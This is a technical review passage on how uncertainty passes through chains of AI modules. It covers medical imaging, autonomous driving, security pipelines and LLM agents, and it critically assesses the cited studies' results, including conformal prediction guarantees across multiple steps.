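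### What can cross the join

| What crosses the join | What the next module needs | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Nothing new | The size and shape of the uncertainty |
| Mean and variance | A formula that uses the variance, or software that draws samples from it | The shape of the distribution, and any correlations unless covariances come too |
| Samples | Nothing new, but it must run once per sample | Rare cases that no sample happens to include |
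| Set or interval | A method that works for every member of the set | How likely each member is |

A mean and a variance can be badly misleading when there are two distinct possibilities. Suppose a car ahead is equally likely to turn left or right, and will end up 10 m from the road's centre line either way. Its mean position is on the centre line, with a standard deviation of 10 m. A normal distribution with these values gives a 24% chance that the car will end up within 3 m of the centre line, when the true chance is zero. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, warns robot builders that a single normal distribution does not properly cover a distribution with two peaks. One remedy is to pass a normal distribution and a probability for each possibility, but the next module must then be able to handle each one separately.

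Samples avoid the problem, since about half of them would put the car on the left and half on the right. They also preserve correlations if the first module draws all parts of each sample together. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) uses samples this way in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A network generates many plausible images from one incomplete scan, and an unchanged analysis program measures a quantity such as organ volume in each. The mean of the measurements is the result, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. This standard deviation covers only uncertainty from the reconstruction. It leaves out errors made by the analysis program, which always gives the same measurement for the same image.

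Sets are useful when there is no good basis for assigning probabilities. For example, a planner might receive the whole region that another car could reach and avoid all of it. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* that this merges likely and unlikely manoeuvres into one large region, so the planner may find no way through and freeze.

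### A medical imaging chain

An MRI scanner does not record an image directly. It records spatial frequencies, from which a computer reconstructs the image. Recording fewer of them shortens the scan but leaves gaps for the reconstruction to fill. Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023), in *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, followed the resulting uncertainty through a second network that estimates brain volume:

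1. The reconstruction network outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel.
2. The software draws 256 images from these, choosing each pixel independently from a normal distribution.
3. The second network estimates a brain volume from each image, along with a variance for its own error.
4. The total variance is the variance of the 256 volumes plus the average of the 256 variances.

The last step applies the law of total variance again, but across two models instead of within an ensemble. The first term is the uncertainty that comes from the reconstruction, and the other is the uncertainty the second network would have even if the image were known.

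The researchers took existing brain images, converted them to frequencies, added noise and removed part of the data. An acceleration factor of 8 means roughly an eighth of the data remains. All volumes in the table are in millilitres. One brain shown in the paper has a true volume of 968 ml.

| Acceleration factor | Standard deviation from reconstruction | Standard deviation from second network | Total | Typical error |
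|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 25.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 81.6 |
| 8 | 24.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |

The reconstruction accounts for only 12 to 14% of the total variance, but the table suggests that longer scans could reduce the total by more than that share. Between factors 2 and 8, the total variance rises by about 830 ml², of which only about 120 ml² is attributed to the reconstruction. Most of the rise is in the second network's share, because its output becomes less certain when its input images are poorer. Feiner and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts are generally correlated. The split therefore shows where uncertainty enters the calculation, but an engineer who wants to know what a longer scan would achieve should compare the totals.

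The split also depends on what the second network predicts. The researchers built two more chains in which that network outputs a category, so they measured uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. When the network predicts the patient's sex from a brain scan, the reconstruction accounts for 45% of the entropy at factor 2 and 52% at factor 8. When it decides whether a knee is left or right, the share is 16% at factor 4 and only 25% at factor 64, where the network is right 96.7% of the time. (Shares of entropy and shares of variance are not strictly comparable.) The reconstruction's uncertainty is therefore of little use for assessing a chain unless one also knows what the next module does with the image.

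The experiments compare good scans with poor ones and show that the final uncertainty responds to worse data. They don't show that passing on uncertainty improves the answers, because they include no chain that passes on only the mean image. The total uncertainty also looks too small. If the typical error in the table is a root mean square, as its ratio to the average absolute error suggests, the stated standard deviation is 16 to 19% below it. The paper lists calibration as unresolved.

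One likely reason is that the method covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Another is that it draws each pixel's value independently. Real reconstruction errors affect many neighbouring pixels at once, and treating such shared errors as independent can make the total uncertainty far too small, as it did with the ten resistors.

### Preparing the second model for uncertain inputs

A second network trained only on clean images may perform poorly on images from an uncertain first module, because they differ from its training data (distribution shift). The average of many plausible images is smoother than any real one, and an image with independent noise in every pixel is grainier. The spread of the second network's outputs may then partly reflect the unfamiliar grain, which has nothing to do with the patient. Feiner and colleagues reduce this problem by training the second network on sampled images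 too, though with 8 samples per scan instead of 256 to save time.

In *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference* (Mehta, Christinck and colleagues, 2022), the second network learns how to use the first network's uncertainty. The paper tests three chains. In one, the first network outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on a brain scan. The second network receives the scan, the outline and a map of how uncertain the outline is at each point, and draws a better outline. Another chain fills in a missing scan and then outlines a tumour, and the third outlines the hippocampus and then estimates the severity of Alzheimer's disease. Passing on the uncertainty improved the final results of all three chains by 1 to 5%. Passing on samples of the first network's output instead brought comparable gains but needed more storage and much more computing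 time.

The second network needs to learn from uncertainties like those the first network produces for new patients. A network tends to be overconfident on the images it was trained on. If the second network learned from the first network's uncertainty maps for those images, it would adapt to misleadingly low uncertainties and then receive higher ones in the clinic. Mehta and colleagues therefore train the two networks separately.

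Feiner and colleagues object that this approach treats the uncertainty map as just another input, so nobody can tell how much of the final uncertainty came from the first network. This may not matter to a hospital that wants the most accurate outline, but it would matter to an assessor who has to find the weakest step.

### A car at an intersection

Xu and colleagues built a chain of modules for a self-driving car that uses several of these formats in turn. In their example, the car approaches an intersection without traffic lights while an oncoming car may go straight, turn left or turn right.

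1. A tracker runs three filters in parallel, one for each possible intention. It raises the probability of those that best match the latest position measurements, and it outputs the three probabilities together with a mean and covariance for the other car's position and motion.
2. A forecaster takes a few points spread around that mean, moves each one along the path for a given intention, and calculates a new mean and covariance at every future time step. It does this for all three intentions.
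3. A collision detector finds the moment at which each forecast comes closest to the self-driving car. It adds the covariance of the car's own position to that of the forecast and calculates a collision probability.
4. A decision module looks at the most likely intention. If its collision probability is at most 1%, the car may use the whole lane. Otherwise, the module marks the area that the other car will sweep through and leaves a rectangle of lane that avoids it.
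5. A planner finds a path inside the rectangle, and a safety filter adjusts the acceleration to keep the car there.

The collision probability in step 3 is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where d is the gap between the cars, σ is the combined standard deviation along the line between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the gap is 0.25 m and the standard deviation is 0.10 m for the forecast and 0.08 m for the car's own position. The combined standard deviation is 0.13 m and the collision probability is about 2.5%, so the car gives way. If the car's own position had no uncertainty, the probability would be 0.6% and the car would drive on. Adding the covariances assumes that the two position errors are independent.

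After step 4, no probabilities remain. The planner receives a rectangle, a set in which it can always find a path. The decision module also drops the two less likely intentions. According to Xu and colleagues, a weighted average over all three could underestimate the risk from an unlikely but dangerous manoeuvre, but ignoring that manoeuvre can underestimate the risk far more. If the other car has a 60% chance of going straight with no risk and a 40% chance of turning left with a collision probability of 50%, the weighted average is 20%, while the most likely intention alone gives zero. Xu and colleagues respond that when the intentions are nearly equally likely, the tracker's covariance grows and so does every collision probability. This helps, but the method doesn't ensure that it helps enough. Using the highest of the three collision probabilities would be more cautious.

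The researchers ran 100 simulated encounters with each version of the system.

| Version | Collisions | Car reached its exit |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0 | 100 |
| Baseline that expects the other car to keep its speed and direction | 36 | 64 |
| Baseline with probability limits inside the planner | 10 | 58 |
| Full chain with a random intention | 29 | 71 |
| Full chain with straight-line forecasts | 9 | 80 |
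| Full chain without position uncertainty | 5 | 95 |

With zero collisions in 100 encounters, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% at a 95% confidence level. The result is still much better than either baseline, and the full chain was also faster, taking 12.7 ms per cycle against 18.0 and 22.6 ms.

The baseline with 10 collisions receives the same intention probabilities and forecasts as the full chain, but its planner cannot always act on them. The planner must keep a clearance that includes 2.33 standard deviations at every future step. Because the covariances grow along the forecast, this clearance can exceed the width of the lane. The planner then has no solution and repeats its last workable command, which happened in 14% of its planning cycles. These failures led to most of the collisions, and in another 32 encounters the car never reached its exit.

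The lower half of the table shows attempts to isolate each source of uncertainty, with mixed success. The version with a random intention treats that intention as certain but is wrong two thirds of the time, so its 29 collisions reflect the harm from false information more than from missing uncertainty. The version in the last row received near-perfect position measurements but crashed more often, because it left too little room for braking. If the measurements really were that good, the position uncertainty in the full chain had been providing extra braking room, and a better position sensor could make the car less safe. But the difference is only 5 collisions against 0, and chance alone would produce one that large about 6% of the time.

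The researchers also drove small robots through a 3 m by 3 m crossing, once for each of the three intentions, without a collision. In a fourth run, one robot zigzagged, which matched none of the intentions. The probabilities swung back and forth, the estimated risk stayed high, and the other robot waited. One run is weak evidence, but it shows how a system can still act cautiously when its list of possible intentions omits the true one.

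### Comparing planners with and without upstream uncertainty

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two forecasting networks that share the same core. Trajectron++ receives the position and motion of each road user. HAICU also receives the probability that the road user belongs to each class, such as car or pedestrian. Both networks express their forecasts as several bell curves, each with a probability, and send them to the same planner. A third forecaster assumes that each road user keeps its current velocity, with a fixed variance.

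The test was closed-loop, meaning the simulated car's actions affect what happens next. The nuPlan benchmark combines several aspects of the driving into one score, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score, 3-second forecasts | Score, 8-second forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

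The ± values are standard errors. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at 8 seconds is too large to be chance, but its lead over the constant-velocity forecaster could be. HAICU did better than Trajectron++ even though its predicted positions were less accurate. The best of its five forecasts missed by 5.7 m on average, compared with 4.7 m for Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues explain that the planner uses the whole predicted distribution, which HAICU predicted better.

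However, the nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU had no class uncertainty to pass on in the driving test. Its advantage must come either from training on another dataset that does contain them or from some other difference between the trained networks. The study therefore supports the claim that planners need good distributions more strongly than the claim that passing class uncertainty along the chain produces them.

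A further test, in which the researchers multiplied all the covariances by factors from 1/4 to 5 before passing them to the planner, supports this reading. With HAICU, a factor of 5 lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.64, and a factor of 1/3 raised it to 0.77, a change within the noise. With Trajectron++, no factor brought the score above 0.58. If a forecaster leaves out a possible right turn, resizing its ellipses does not add one along that path.

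Some uncertainty isn't worth passing on or resolving. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) samples plausible versions of a traffic scene, runs the planner's cost calculation on each, and estimates how much the cost would fall if the true version were known. When the best plan is the same in every version, identifying the true one would not lower the cost, even if the perception module's output is highly uncertain.

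### Bounds through a chain of classifiers

Sometimes engineers know so little about a module that they can give only a range for its performance. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) simulates this situation for software security. In the simulated chain, a classifier flags code that looks vulnerable, a second tool tries to repair the flagged code, and a classifier with the same performance as the first then checks the repairs. Performance here means recall, the share of vulnerable samples that the classifier detects.

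Suppose a chain receives 1,000 vulnerable samples, its first classifier and final check each have a recall of 0.74, and its repair tool succeeds half the time. The first classifier flags 740 samples and misses 260. The tool repairs 370 of the 740. Of the 370 failed repairs, the final check catches 274 and accepts 96. The chain therefore appears to have repaired 466 samples but has repaired only 370. In total, 356 vulnerable samples are now treated as safe, 37% more than after the first classifier. In general, the chain's true repair rate is the tool's success rate multiplied by the first classifier's recall.

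Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,328 recall values from 115 publications. The values ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. A new detector's recall distribution is unknown, so the simulator uses a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose every distribution with that minimum, maximum and mean. It draws lower and upper values of recall from the box and runs the chain with both. The baseline is the single figure that developers usually publish.

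| Repair tool's success rate | Repair rate of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.07 to 1.00 |

The paper's AI case study is AIBugHunter, which combines a detector with a published recall of 0.86 and a repair tool with a success rate of 0.44. The simulation puts the overall repair rate between 0.03 and 0.47, and the paper stresses that 0.03 is an order of magnitude below 0.44. But 0.44 is the wrong figure for the whole chain because it leaves out the detector. Multiplying the two published values gives 0.38. The rest of the drop comes from replacing the detector's published recall with the worst value in the literature. That substitution is reasonable for a buyer who knows nothing about the detector, but much too pessimistic for an engineer who has tested it.

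The paper's worst-case results are also inconsistent. If all the code is vulnerable and the tool repairs half of what it receives, a recall of 0.07 should leave more than 96% of the code vulnerable. But the paper reports an upper limit of 67%, which corresponds to a recall of about 0.67.

Mezzi and colleagues assume in their simulator that the repair tool never damages good code and that repaired code is as easy to classify as any other. They also treat the final check as independent of the first, although the same classifier would probably flag code again if the tool had failed to change it. They plan to relax the first two assumptions and to test a real chain. The journal version, *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines* (2025), keeps one case study instead of two.

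### Systems without visible joins

Developers of an end-to-end system train perception, prediction and planning together as one network, so they do not have to decide in advance what format to pass between modules, such as a mean and a covariance. The layers pass on whatever helped produce good driving in training, and the early layers learn to preserve the details that matter for the final decision. The planning part learns from the perception part's actual output, which avoids training it on clean inputs and then giving it uncertain ones.

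Even with joint training, the planner in an ordinary end-to-end system has no mechanism for recognising perception's uncertainty about a scene or compensating for it, according to *SUPER-AD* (2025). The paper proposes estimating that uncertainty explicitly and giving it to the planner as guidance, which brings back something like a join between the two.

Joint training also needs data in which each case is labelled with the correct answer for the final task and usually for the steps in between. Driving companies can record such data. Mehta and colleagues note that in medicine, labels for reconstruction, outlining and diagnosis seldom exist for the same images, so developers often have to build a modular chain.

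Senanayake gives interpretability and ease of design and debugging as the traditional reasons for building robots from modules. These reasons matter even more for safety assurance. Xu and colleagues can explain a decision to give way with a 79% probability that the other car will go straight and a 42% probability of collision if it does. An assessor can compare both figures with what other cars did over many encounters, without needing any crashes. An end-to-end system has no such intermediate figures unless its developers add them, so most of the evidence has to come from testing the whole system, where the failures that matter most are also the rarest.

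## Can a safety limit or guarantee hold for the whole chain?

The methods so far estimate uncertainty, and several of their estimates were too small when researchers compared them with actual errors. An assessor would rather have a limit that holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, such as an interval that contains the true depth for at least 95% of cracks. A technique called conformal prediction gives such intervals for a single model. Engineers can extend it to a chain, but extra steps usually weaken the guarantee or widen the intervals.

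### Conformal prediction for one model

Suppose technicians have cut open 99 cracked welds that the image model never saw in training, and have measured the cracks. These 99 cases are the calibration data. To get intervals with 90% coverage, the engineers take four steps:

1. Choose a score that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Here it is the absolute difference between the reading and the measured depth.
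2. Calculate the score for all 99 cracks and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th score as the threshold. In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new crack, report every depth whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 mm and the reading is 4.0 mm, the interval runs from 3.2 to 4.8 mm.

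A counting argument shows why this works. If the new crack comes from the same population as the other 99, its still unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how the network works. A poor network still gets 90% coverage, but with wider intervals.

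The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cracks was equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but cracks from an unfamiliar steel would not, and the guarantee would no longer hold. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) also interpret the method as a permutation test, a statistical test based on reshuffling the data.

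The same steps work for a classifier. The score can be one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the result is a set of labels, such as "fatigue or corrosion".

Very small miss rates need a lot of calibration data. For a miss rate of 0.0002, the engineers would need at least 4,999 cracks. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list and the interval becomes infinite. The earlier calculations reached such small probabilities only by assuming a normal distribution.

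### Coverage is an average

Suppose 80% of the plant's cracks are fatigue cracks and 20% are corrosion cracks, and the intervals have 95% coverage for fatigue cracks but 70% for corrosion cracks. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the intervals miss 30% of the corrosion cracks. Engineers can calibrate each type separately if they know the type in advance and have enough cracks of each. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average within each type, not for the particular weld that the operator is worried about.

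The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cracks that the technicians might have cut open. The operator has only one such set, and coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) choose a stricter threshold, so that coverage reaches the target for 99% of possible calibration sets. An assessor should expect to see this 99% confidence level next to the coverage figure.

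### Three steps in a row

Suppose three steps of the weld chain each have 95% coverage. The first gives an interval for the depth, the second gives a set of possible crack types, and the third gives an interval for the growth rate of each type. Each misses in at most 5% of cases, so at least one misses in at most 5 + 5 + 5 = 15% of cases, and all three are right in at least 85%. This is the union bound, and it holds no matter how the misses depend on one another.

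To guarantee 95% coverage for the chain, the three miss rates must add up to no more than 5%. If the 5% is divided equally, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction, each step needs about 98.3% coverage.

| Steps | Joint coverage if each step has 95% | The same, if misses are independent | Coverage needed from each step for 95% jointly | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 19 |
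| 3 | at least 85% | 86% | 98.3% | 59 |
| 10 | at least 50% | 60% | 99.5% | 199 |
| 20 | no guarantee | 36% | 99.75% | 399 |

In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) proves that the figures for independent misses are also valid lower limits if each step keeps its 95% coverage in the cases where all earlier steps were right, a weaker condition than independence. For three steps, this limit is less than one percentage point higher than the one from the union bound. If all three steps missed the same difficult cracks, joint coverage could be as high as 95%, but the engineers would need evidence of that.

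Exchangeability is also in doubt for language-model agents, which often take dozens of steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's earlier decisions change which situations it faces later, so the later steps may not resemble the calibration data.

### Passing on the whole set

A coverage guarantee applies to the whole set, not to any one member. If the crack classifier outputs "fatigue or corrosion" and the growth model uses only "fatigue", the 95% guarantee no longer applies to the growth model's input. The growth model has to make a prediction for each type, and the forecast has to include both results.

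In the earlier example, the crack growth rate was 0.26 mm a year for fatigue and 0.46 mm for corrosion, each with a standard deviation of 0.06 mm. If the conformal intervals match those of a normal distribution, 95% coverage per step gives a depth of 3.0 to 5.0 mm and a growth rate of 0.14 to 0.58 mm a year. The forecast interval is then 3.7 to 7.9 mm, just inside the 8.0 mm limit, but the chain is guaranteed only 85% coverage. Raising coverage to 98.3% per step raises the chain's guarantee to 95%, but it widens the forecast interval to 3.4 to 8.2 mm, which exceeds the limit, so the weld fails the check. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, put the chance of exceeding the limit at 0.00036.

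The sets grow partly because each step gets a smaller miss rate and partly because the forecast has to include every crack type. The forecast also combines the deepest crack with the fastest crack growth, however unlikely that combination is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (2024) limits how much the sets grow by applying conformal prediction again at intermediate points in a program, which is possible when engineers know the full program in advance.

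Dixit and colleagues pass sets of possible chair positions to the planner of a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A detector draws boxes around the chairs, and each calibration case is an entire room. A room's score is how far the boxes must expand to enclose every visible chair from every viewpoint in a fixed sample of places where the robot might stand. For a target of 85%, the threshold was 0.73 m, so the boxes are expanded by that distance and the planner avoids everything inside them. The planned path is safe wherever the chairs are within the boxes, so planning adds no further misses, and the 85% applies to the whole chain without a union bound. This holds only if the chairs don't move and the robot knows its own position.

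Taking the worst viewpoint in each room matters because the planner decides where the robot goes and therefore what its sensor sees. If engineers calibrate with images from one planner's routes and then change the boxes, the routes change too. The new images are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones, although the rooms still are. This approach also lets the robot shrink the boxes as it walks by keeping only the area where successive boxes overlap, since that overlap is correct if the boxes are correct from every viewpoint.

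In tests with a real robot in 30 rooms, 27 of the 30 runs (90%) were safe. This is above the target, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as low as 76% at a 95% confidence level. A version that calibrated on the average viewpoint expanded the boxes by only 0.02 m. It misclassified occupied space as free in every room and hit a chair in half of them.

### Calibrating the end of the chain

If engineers have enough cases with known final outcomes, they can treat the whole chain as one model and calibrate its final output. This needs no union bound, and errors that cancel along the way don't widen the interval. The five-year wait rules this out for the weld. The result also would not show which step to improve. Several recent methods are designed to keep some advantages of both approaches.

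*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) scores each case by its largest score at any step. All the steps are within a common threshold exactly when this largest score is, so applying ordinary conformal prediction to it guarantees joint coverage. The scores need to be comparable across steps, because otherwise a step with generally higher scores will set the threshold for all of them.

Kotte tested this on a chain that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each a type. With a target of 90%, calibrating each step separately at 90% gave a joint coverage of 86.5%, the Bonferroni correction gave 93.4%, and using the largest score gave 96.4%. The last figure is suspiciously high, though Kotte presents it as an advantage. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage should in theory be between 90.0 and 90.1% unless many scores are tied. At a target of 80%, the same method reached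 only 76.6%.

A more basic problem with the experiment is that, according to the paper's formulas, the scores use the probability of the model's top answer instead of the correct answer. The percentages then measure how often the scores for new sentences stay below a threshold, and are weak evidence of how often the sets contain the correct answer. The mathematical argument for the method is simple and doesn't depend on this experiment.

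*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) calibrates the final output and splits its error between the two steps. The downstream part is the error the second model makes when it receives the true intermediate value. The upstream part is how much the size of that error changes when the second model receives the first model's output instead.

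Suppose that the image model reads a crack's depth as 4.0 mm, the true depth is 4.3 mm, and the crack is 6.0 mm deep five years later. A forecast that adds 1.5 mm gives 5.5 mm from the reading and 5.8 mm from the true depth. The total error is 0.5 mm. The downstream part is 0.2 mm, the error left when the forecast starts from the true depth, and the upstream part is the remaining 0.3 mm. Each part gets its own threshold, and the final interval extends by the sum of the two thresholds. If their miss rates are 4% and 6%, the union bound gives coverage of at least 90%.

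The split can mislead when errors cancel. If the crack had reached 5.65 mm instead, both forecasts would have missed by 0.15 mm, and the upstream part would have been zero even though the reading was off by 0.3 mm.

Li considers chains whose steps come from different suppliers, who may not share the scores that Kotte's method needs. In Li's example, one language-model step classifies network traffic and the next identifies the type of attack. With the Bonferroni correction, joint coverage averaged 92.7% against a target of 90%. An auditor who can see both steps' results for the same cases can count joint failures directly. With a large enough sample, this gave a limit on the failure rate 13.7% tighter than the union bound. An auditor with only a certificate for each step and a bound on how often both fail together got a limit only 0.6% tighter. When Li ran calibrated classifiers on traffic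 from a different dataset, their prediction sets missed the correct label every time.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an error budget among language models that try a question in turn. The first model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question to a larger one. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong. It uses 2 percentage points of the budget, although its error rate on the questions it answers is 20%. Since at most one model answers each question, these shares add up exactly to the total error rate, whereas the union bound would give only an upper limit.

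In the main comparison, the budget allowed wrong accepted answers for up to 45% of all questions, which is far too loose for safety. Questions that every model rejects don't count towards the budget, even though the system still answers them. Compared with calibrating only the whole system, dividing the budget among the models lowered the rate of wrong accepted answers by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points on three benchmarks, and it also shows which model exceeds its share.

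| Method | What the guarantee covers | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain as one model | Final output | Final outcomes |
| Bonferroni | Every step jointly | Correct answers for each step, possibly from different cases |
| Kotte | Every step jointly | Scores and correct answers for all steps on the same cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final output, with the error split in two | True intermediate and final values for the same cases |
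| Sun and colleagues | Wrong answers that a model accepts | Questions with known answers, with a separate set for each model |

For the weld, only the Bonferroni method is practical today. The engineers can calibrate the depth estimate on welds they cut open and the growth-rate estimate on cracks others have tracked for years.

### Working back from a system requirement

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, start from a requirement for the whole system and derive what a module's uncertainty measure must satisfy. The requirement is

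P(C(u) > c) < α

Here u is the system's output, such as a car's planned path, and C(u) is the cost of that output, for example a number that rises as the path gets closer to other cars. The designers choose the limit c and the permitted probability α of exceeding it.

The derivation uses assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The system's contract is the requirement above. The engineers get the planner's contract by measuring how the planner behaves. The quotient, named by analogy with division, is what the forecaster must then guarantee.

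The planner's performance depends on whether the forecaster's uncertainty is high when its error is large. Let l stand for a combination of uncertainty and error, such as "low uncertainty, large error", and z for the type of situation, such as another car being near or far. The law of total probability turns the requirement into

Σ P(C(u) > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z) < α

where the sum runs over all combinations of l and z. The first factor describes the planner, and engineers estimate it by running the planner on many cases. The last factor is how often each situation occurs. The middle factor belongs to the forecaster, and the inequality shows which values of it are acceptable.

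An invented example with a single type of situation and α = 0.025 shows how this works:

| Forecaster's error and uncertainty | Chance that the planner exceeds c | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error, low uncertainty | 0.01 | 80% | 90% |
| Small error, high uncertainty | 0.02 | 10% | 0% |
| Large error, low uncertainty | 0.20 | 5% | 10% |
| Large error, high uncertainty | 0.05 | 5% | 0% |
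| Chance for the whole system | | 0.0225 | 0.029 |

Both forecasters make large errors in 10% of cases, but A reports high uncertainty in half of those and B in none. Only A meets the requirement. The engineers could also keep B and improve the planner. If this reduced the 0.20 to 0.10, the total for B would be 0.019.

In the first case study, Deglurkar and colleagues ran a driving system with a forecaster, a planner and a controller on 12,452 recorded cases from Boston and Singapore. They held each forecast fixed and varied its uncertainty value. One planner kept further away from the nearest car when uncertainty was high. Higher values generally made its plans safer but lowered overall driving quality, because the car strayed from its lane or made less progress towards its goal. The safety requirement therefore allows a forecaster to report high uncertainty often, while a requirement on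 overall driving quality allows it only rarely.

Another planner gave more weight to staying in its lane as uncertainty rose. In most situations it did best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and worse at both higher and lower values. This points to a fault in how the planner uses the uncertainty value, which a test of the forecaster alone would not have found.

The second case study is a Boeing system that warns pilots before landing of vehicles on the runway. A detector finds possible vehicles in camera images and gives each a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to decide whether the vehicle exists. In this case, l is the calibration error of the detector's scores. Poor calibration most affected the simplest tracker, which used each score as it arrived. It had less effect on two others that used the mean and variance of recent scores, so they can meet the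 same system requirement with a less well-calibrated detector.

Making a module use uncertainty can make the system more fragile. A further analysis measured how much disturbance each design tolerates before its average performance becomes worse than a set limit. For the runway system, the disturbance was a change in image brightness. The tracker that ignored confidence scores stayed within the missed-vehicle limit over 93% of the tested range and within the false-alarm limit over 80%. At normal brightness, the best uncertainty-aware tracker missed slightly fewer vehicles (a rate of 0.204 against 0.217), but it stayed within the two limits over only 82% and 17% of the range.

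The resulting specification is an estimate, whereas conformal prediction gives a guarantee. Deglurkar and colleagues obtained the planner's and tracker's probabilities by counting cases, without error margins, and the runway data came from only 12 test scenarios. The analysis also treats each decision separately, so it leaves out how one decision affects the next input. The planner's probabilities may also change if the forecaster is replaced. Two forecasters can make equally large errors with equal uncertainty, but the planner will not be equally safe with both if one tends to place the other car too far away and the second tends to place it too close.

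### Predicting the chance of staying safe

An end-to-end system that steers from camera images has no separate modules to set requirements for. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) add a second system that uses the same images to predict the chance of being safe a certain number of frames later. They tested it on a simulated racing car that should stay on the track, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that should stay in its lane.

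Some of the paper's predictors are single networks. Others are chains in which one network compresses the images, another forecasts what comes next, and a third checks whether the forecast is safe. The paper concludes that chains do better over long horizons, but its results are mixed. In predictions for the racing car 180 frames ahead, one of the four chains beat all the single networks on a combined measure of accuracy, and the other three did worse than all the single networks.

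In these chains, one step's errors can also mislead the next. On real images of the racing track, the judging network classified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe. On strongly distorted images from the forecaster, that rate rose to 53%. Adjusting the network to each new image, without labels, reduced it to 7%.

Yes-or-no predictions were unreliable for the racing car. At 180 frames, the predictors labelled 34 to 54% of unsafe situations as safe. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the probability of safety, which they calibrate in two stages. They first rescale the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. They then group predictions with similar probabilities into bins, draw many random samples from each bin, and use conformal prediction to bound the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of cases that were actually safe.

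| | Racing car | Cart and pole | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error before rescaling | 0.139 | 0.739 | 0.280 |
| Average calibration error after rescaling | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.075 |
| Average conformal bound on the gap | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| How often the bound held (target 95%) | 96.2% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The calibration errors are for one of the single networks at its longest horizon. The bounds held slightly more often than the target, but they are wide for safety purposes. If the predictor gives the racing car a 95% chance of staying on the track and the bound is 0.09, the true frequency for such predictions could be anywhere from 86% to 100%, so the risk of leaving the track could be as high as 14%. The guarantee also applies only to averages over a bin, and only relative to the recorded data the samples came from. Drawing more samples from the same recordings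 would not strengthen it.

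## Why do well-calibrated steps not make a well-calibrated chain?

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps, such as finding a document, extracting a number or calling a tool. If the model outputs a confidence for each step, engineers can multiply them to estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. If each confidence is 99%, the product falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this calculation only as a baseline, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. When those assumptions fail, the product can be far from the true success rate even if the confidence for every step is well calibrated.

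### Two kinds of calibration

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) define calibration at two levels in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

**Step-level calibration** is ordinary calibration, applied to the stated confidence of each step.

**Trajectory-level calibration** concerns forecasts, made during a run, of whether the run will eventually succeed. Of all the runs with a 70% forecast after step 5, 70% should succeed. The same must hold after every other step separately, so that forecasts that are too low early on can't offset later ones that are too high.

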